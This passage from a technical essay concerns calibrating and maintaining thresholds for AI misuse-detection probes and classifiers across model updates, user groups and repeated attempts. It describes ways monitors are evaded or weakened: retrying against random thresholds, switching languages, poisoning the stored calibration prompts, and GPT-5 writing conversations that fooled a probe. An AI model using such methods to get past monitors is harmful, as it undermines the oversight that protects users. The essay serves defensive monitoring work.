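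A monitor's AUROC can change little while its performance at the threshold changes a lot. The median AUROC of Duan's high-stakes probes fell by only 0.014, but the share of high-stakes cases they caught at an FPR of 1% fell by 11.7 percentage points.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured what happens when the threshold also stays the same. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. The table gives their two most extreme results and the net benefit per million requests that those error rates would produce in the invented service.

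| Update | AUROC | FPR | TPR | Net benefit at R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 0.917 → 0.911 | 1.0% → 15.1% | 40% → 79% | 30 → −72 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | about 1% → 0.06% | 74% → 37% | 64 → 36 |

After the first update, the safeguard would be much worse than having no safeguard. After the second, it would miss more than twice as many harmful requests, and users would notice only fewer refusals. Yet neither probe would count as stale under Duan's criteria or under the similar rule in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), which requires AUROC to fall by at least 0.05.

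Such large shifts may be less common in practice. The FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first of the study's two groups, but most of those updates turned a base model into a chat model, which a developer would normally do before launch. The second group mostly tested updates to models that were already chat models. In that group, the FPR at least doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. In the two tests where it at least doubled, the way the software formatted the prompt also changed. No model in the study had more than 9 billion parameters.

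Most of the change in FPR came from changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, an update multiplies the FPR by

Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, μ₁ and σ₁ are the same figures afterwards, and Q(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of harmless requests. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the same threshold flags 3.4%.

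To use this formula, a developer only has to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model. Shire and Kim tested it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. It detected 92% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved, and correctly raised no alarm in 90% of the rest. Counting how many stored prompts now reached the threshold worked about as well, while a check based on AUROC detected only 2% of the cases in which the FPR had changed that much.

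#### Resetting the threshold

Choosing a new threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests of the first group, but it didn't always restore the TPR. After the first Mistral update, the probe with its reset threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before. The target FPR may also no longer be the best one, because the ROC curve has changed. The developer should reset the threshold at once, then use both harmless and harmful examples to search again for the threshold with the highest net benefit.

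Duan suggests another repair, which maps the new activations back onto the old ones and keeps the original probe. This restored enough AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. But when Shire and Kim tried two versions of it, one left the FPR off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and the other did so in 13. A developer who repairs a probe this way should still check its threshold.

Resetting the threshold on live traffic, so that it flags the same share of requests as before, is riskier. If the share of harmful requests rose from 1% to 5% at the time of the update, this method cut the TPR to between 21% and 32%. Any rule that automatically holds the number of alarms steady also weakens the safeguard when misuse increases.

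The stored prompts must also be harmless. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% false-positive target, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. The developer should check the highest-scoring prompts by hand and restrict who can edit the set.

### Ten attempts from one account

Error rates per request understate how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed at least once. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.58% of short attacks. If each attempt independently has that chance of being missed, the probability that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9142¹⁰, or about 59%. But the probability that all ten get through without triggering an alarm is about 1 in 46 billion.

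The attempts are unlikely to be independent. If one person's requests are all easy to catch or all easy to miss, the chance that at least one gets through could be as low as 8.58%, but an attacker whose requests get through would never set off an alarm. The real figures probably lie between this case and full independence.

Repeated misuse usually triggers several alarms, so a developer can set a second threshold on the number of alarms per account. The next table uses the same probe's error rates and assumes that attempts are independent.

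| Ten requests from | Chance of an alarm per request | At least one alarm | At least three alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.004% |
| Someone asking harmless security questions | 6.7% | 50% | 2.5% |
| An attacker | 91.4% | almost certain | almost certain |

Suspending accounts after one alarm would affect far too many harmless users. Suspending them after three alarms would almost always stop an attacker within ten attempts and would rarely affect an ordinary user. It would also lower the attacker's chance of getting at least one answer from 59% to about 24%, which is the chance that at least one of the first three attempts gets through.

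The same rule would wrongly flag security professionals far more often than ordinary users. They face about ten times as many false alarms per request but are over 600 times as likely to reach three alarms in ten requests. If 100,000 harmless users each make ten requests a day and 4% of them ask only about security, the rule would flag about 105 harmless accounts a day, about 101 of them belonging to security professionals. A person should therefore review an account before the developer closes it, and 105 cases a day is few enough to review.

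The account threshold needs its own cost ratio because closing a harmless account does much more damage than refusing one request, and leaving an attacker's account open lets the attacker keep trying. Closing accounts is less effective if attackers can easily open new ones.

### When misuse depends on the threshold

Making a safeguard stricter can change both the prevalence and the TPR, which the calculations so far treat as fixed. Some people stop trying, which lowers the prevalence, and others change their requests, which lowers the TPR. When Blandfort and Graham had GPT-5 write high-stakes conversations to fool a probe with a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose from 8% in the first batch to about 64% in later rounds, after GPT-5 had received feedback. A TPR measured on past attacks may therefore be much higher than the TPR on current ones.

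Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. An inspector decides how strictly to check, and another player decides whether to break the rules. Suppose someone gains g from a harmful answer and loses L if an alarm leads to a penalty, such as a closed account. An attempt is worthwhile if (1 − TPR) × g is greater than TPR × L, which means

TPR < g / (g + L).

If a block carries no penalty, L is zero and the monitor discourages no one unless its TPR is 100%. If losing the account would hurt a user as much as getting the answer would help them, a TPR above 50% is enough to discourage them.

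Now suppose the invented service has R = 1,000 and two settings, a strict one with a 1% FPR and 95% TPR and a loose one with a 0.1% FPR and 80% TPR. Would-be misusers give up under the strict setting but not the loose one. If misuse becomes rare, the developer can save money by switching to the loose setting, but then misuse returns. In the game's equilibrium, about 60 requests per million are harmful, the rate at which both settings cost the developer the same. A heavier penalty doesn't change that rate, but it lets the developer use the strict setting less often, which reduces false refusals. A developer can do better than this equilibrium by committing to the strict setting in advance, because misusers then have no reason to expect the developer to relax it.

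Real misusers want different things and don't know the TPR, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, a developer may be tempted to relax a threshold that has reduced misuse, and should compare thresholds using the amount of misuse expected under each one. Suppose the 1% setting has reduced harmful requests from 100 to 40 a day, and the daily cost is now equivalent to 12,000 false refusals. Switching to 0.1% would lower that cost to 9,000 if harmful requests stayed at 40, but raise it to 21,000 if they returned to 100.

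#### Random thresholds

In theory, varying the threshold randomly between requests can deter misuse with fewer false refusals than a fixed threshold. If people give up on misuse once the average TPR reaches 85%, the developer can apply the 1% FPR threshold to a random third of requests and the 0.1% FPR threshold to the rest. The average FPR is then 0.4%, compared with 1% if every request gets the 1% threshold. Randomness also makes it harder to learn which scores are just low enough to avoid refusal.

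People can get around a random threshold, like random reviews, by trying again. A harmful request that only the stricter setting would stop has a two-in-three chance of getting through on the first attempt and a 96% chance within three attempts. The developer could instead draw one threshold per account and keep it for a month, but a person with several accounts would get several draws. Two harmless users could also get different answers to the same question by chance. A fixed threshold with penalties for repeated alarms seems better for most services.

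### Who gets the false refusals

A low overall FPR can hide a high FPR in a small group of cases. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text-based monitor with the 5% limit had an overall FPR of 2.7%, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging app, where the FPR was 14.3% (2 of 14 cases). With so few cases, the true rate for Slack could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. Updates can also make FPRs more uneven across groups. After Mistral 7B changed from a base model to a chat model, one of Shire and Kim's probes flagged 48% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 5%.

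#### The case for one threshold

If the scores are calibrated probabilities and a false refusal has the same cost for everyone, the best threshold is 1/(1 + R) for everyone, and any other rule has a higher total cost. False positive rates will still differ between groups, because some groups send more harmless requests that look suspicious. Making the rates equal would sometimes mean blocking one person's request while allowing someone else's that is more likely to be harmful. A single threshold also requires no information about who the user is.

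This argument fails when the same score means different things for different groups. A probe trained mostly on English might give higher scores to harmless requests in Swahili. A score of 0.91 would then indicate a lower probability of harm in Swahili than in English, so using it as the cut-off for both would only appear to treat them equally. Wang and colleagues tested mainly English datasets, so we can't tell from their results how large such differences are. A developer has to measure them for each language it serves.

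#### The case for different thresholds

Different thresholds make sense when groups differ in what a score means, how common harmful requests are, or how much harm a refusal does. The developer can correct for language automatically by calibrating the scores separately for each language. The developer should aim for the same threshold probability in every language, since attackers can translate their requests into whichever language has the most lenient rule.

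When setting thresholds by profession, the developer has to distinguish people who work in a field from people who ask about it. Suppose 4% of requests concern security and all the attacks are among them, so about one security request in 400 is harmful. At the selected probe's error rates, about 3% of alarms on security requests are genuine, which is enough to justify blocking the average flagged request at R = 100. The lenient threshold should therefore apply to people in a verified-access programme, whose requests are harmful much less often, rather than to everyone who asks about security.

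Each additional threshold also needs its own data. Certifying an FPR below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 harmless cases from each group.

#### The case for a cap

A third option is one threshold with a limit on the FPR of the worst-affected group. Gao writes this as

max over groups k of FPR_k(t) ≤ α,

where t is the threshold and α is the limit. The cap protects small groups whose false refusals hardly affect the average, and outsiders can check it without agreeing on R.

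A cap on how often a monitor flags one group's harmless requests can also let more harm through. Kramár and colleagues' final setting flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, and their earlier one flagged 2.0%. A cap of 2.1% would rule out the final setting and leave the earlier one, which misses about eight more attacks in every 100. With security questions at 4% of harmless traffic and R = 1,000, the earlier setting is better only if refusing a security question is at least 1.8 times as bad as refusing an ordinary request. That is plausible for someone whose job depends on the answer, but the developer should state that judgment openly.

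Caps also need a lot of data when there are many groups. Showing that ten groups all meet a 0.1% cap, with 95% confidence overall, takes about 5,300 harmless cases per group. Whether a group with 14 cases met its cap would depend mostly on chance.

It seems best to start with one threshold probability for all groups and to calibrate scores separately wherever the same score corresponds to a different probability of harm. A cap on each group's false refusal rate works well as a trigger for investigation. If a group exceeds the cap, better training data for that group may reduce its false refusals without letting more harm through, which a higher threshold can't do.

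### A maintenance routine

The following schedule would suit a large service. A smaller one could do the same checks less often.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every day | Compare the number of alarms with its limits, and review a random sample of alarms |
| Every month | Audit a random sample of all traffic, and examine appeals and FPRs by group |
| Before each model update | Re-score stored harmless and harmful prompts, and reset the threshold if necessary |
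| Every three months | Test with newly written harmful requests, and reconsider R |

#### Alarm limits

For a service that averages 1,080 alarms a day, limits of 980 and 1,180 would produce a false warning about once a year if only chance affected the total. Real traffic also varies with weekends and news, so the limits should come from several months of past data, with separate limits for each product and language.

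More sensitive tests can detect gradual changes. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) used two such tests to decide when to retune software that reuses earlier answers to similar questions. One compares each new batch of cases with the original rate. The other adds up small deviations, case by case, until the total passes a limit. Neither raised a false alarm on the one stable data stream. The paper describes the method as a prototype.

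A drift detector can itself raise too many false alarms. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compared three detectors for safety classifiers, all set to allow false alarms 30% of the time. Two detected every attack campaign, but the third raised an alarm in all 90 runs that had no drift. Before relying on a detector, a developer should test it on past periods when nothing changed.

#### Audits and stored prompts

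Random audits of unflagged traffic keep the prevalence estimate up to date, but they are slow to reveal a fall in the TPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, an audit of 100,000 requests from the invented service would find about two missed harms. If the TPR halved, it would find about six, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Testing the probe on stored harmful prompts is a faster way to check it after a model update. Shire and Kim kept 47 to 99 labelled prompts for each of three categories of harm and compared how many the probe caught before and after the update. With 60 prompts, a fall from 74% to 37% is obvious, but a fall of five percentage points is only three prompts. The developer has to keep these prompts secret and add new ones regularly, because testing on old prompts can't detect changes in attackers' behaviour.

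#### Appeals

Appeals can reveal kinds of false refusal that nobody thought to test for. They don't reliably measure how common those refusals are, because some people are more willing to complain than others. If 5% of wrongly refused biologists appeal but only 1% of wrongly refused students do, the error rate will look five times higher for biologists even when it is the same for both groups. The developer should use appeals to find problems and random reviews to measure how common they are. Users also need to know when a safeguard has acted, because they can't appeal an edit they don't know about.

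#### When to choose a new threshold

The developer should choose again in any of these situations:

- The model, the probe or the prompt format changes.
- Reviews confirm that a change in the number of alarms reflects a real change in the FPR or the prevalence.
- An audit moves the prevalence past the point where another setting is better, such as 60 harmful requests per million for the invented service at R = 1,000.
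- The cost ratio changes, for example because the model gains a dangerous ability or the safeguard starts using a milder response.
- A group's FPR exceeds its cap.

If misuse has fallen, the current threshold may be the reason, so the developer should check this before raising it. The developer can test this by raising the threshold for a small random share of accounts and seeing whether misuse returns there, though this risks some extra harm.

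A new classifier should also meet fixed conditions before it goes live. *Regime-Conditional Verification* requires an updated classifier to catch a minimum share of harm and stay under a limit on blocked harmless requests. The retrained classifier caught more harm but exceeded the blocking limit in four of five runs. After the researchers added a probe refitted on 300 newly labelled cases, all five runs met both conditions.

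#### Keeping a record

For every change, the developer should record the old and new thresholds, the model version, the test data, both error rates, and the values of π and R. The record should also state who proposed the change, who approved it and why, and when someone will check whether it worked. At least one approver should be responsible for missed harms, because complaints about refusals arrive every day while most missed harms are never discovered.

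The record also shows gradual changes. A series of small threshold increases, each a reasonable response to complaints, could move the invented service from an FPR of 1% to 0.01%. An FPR of 1% makes sense only if R is above 600, and 0.01% only if R is below 30. The weight given to missed harms would therefore have fallen at least twentyfold without anyone deciding to lower it.
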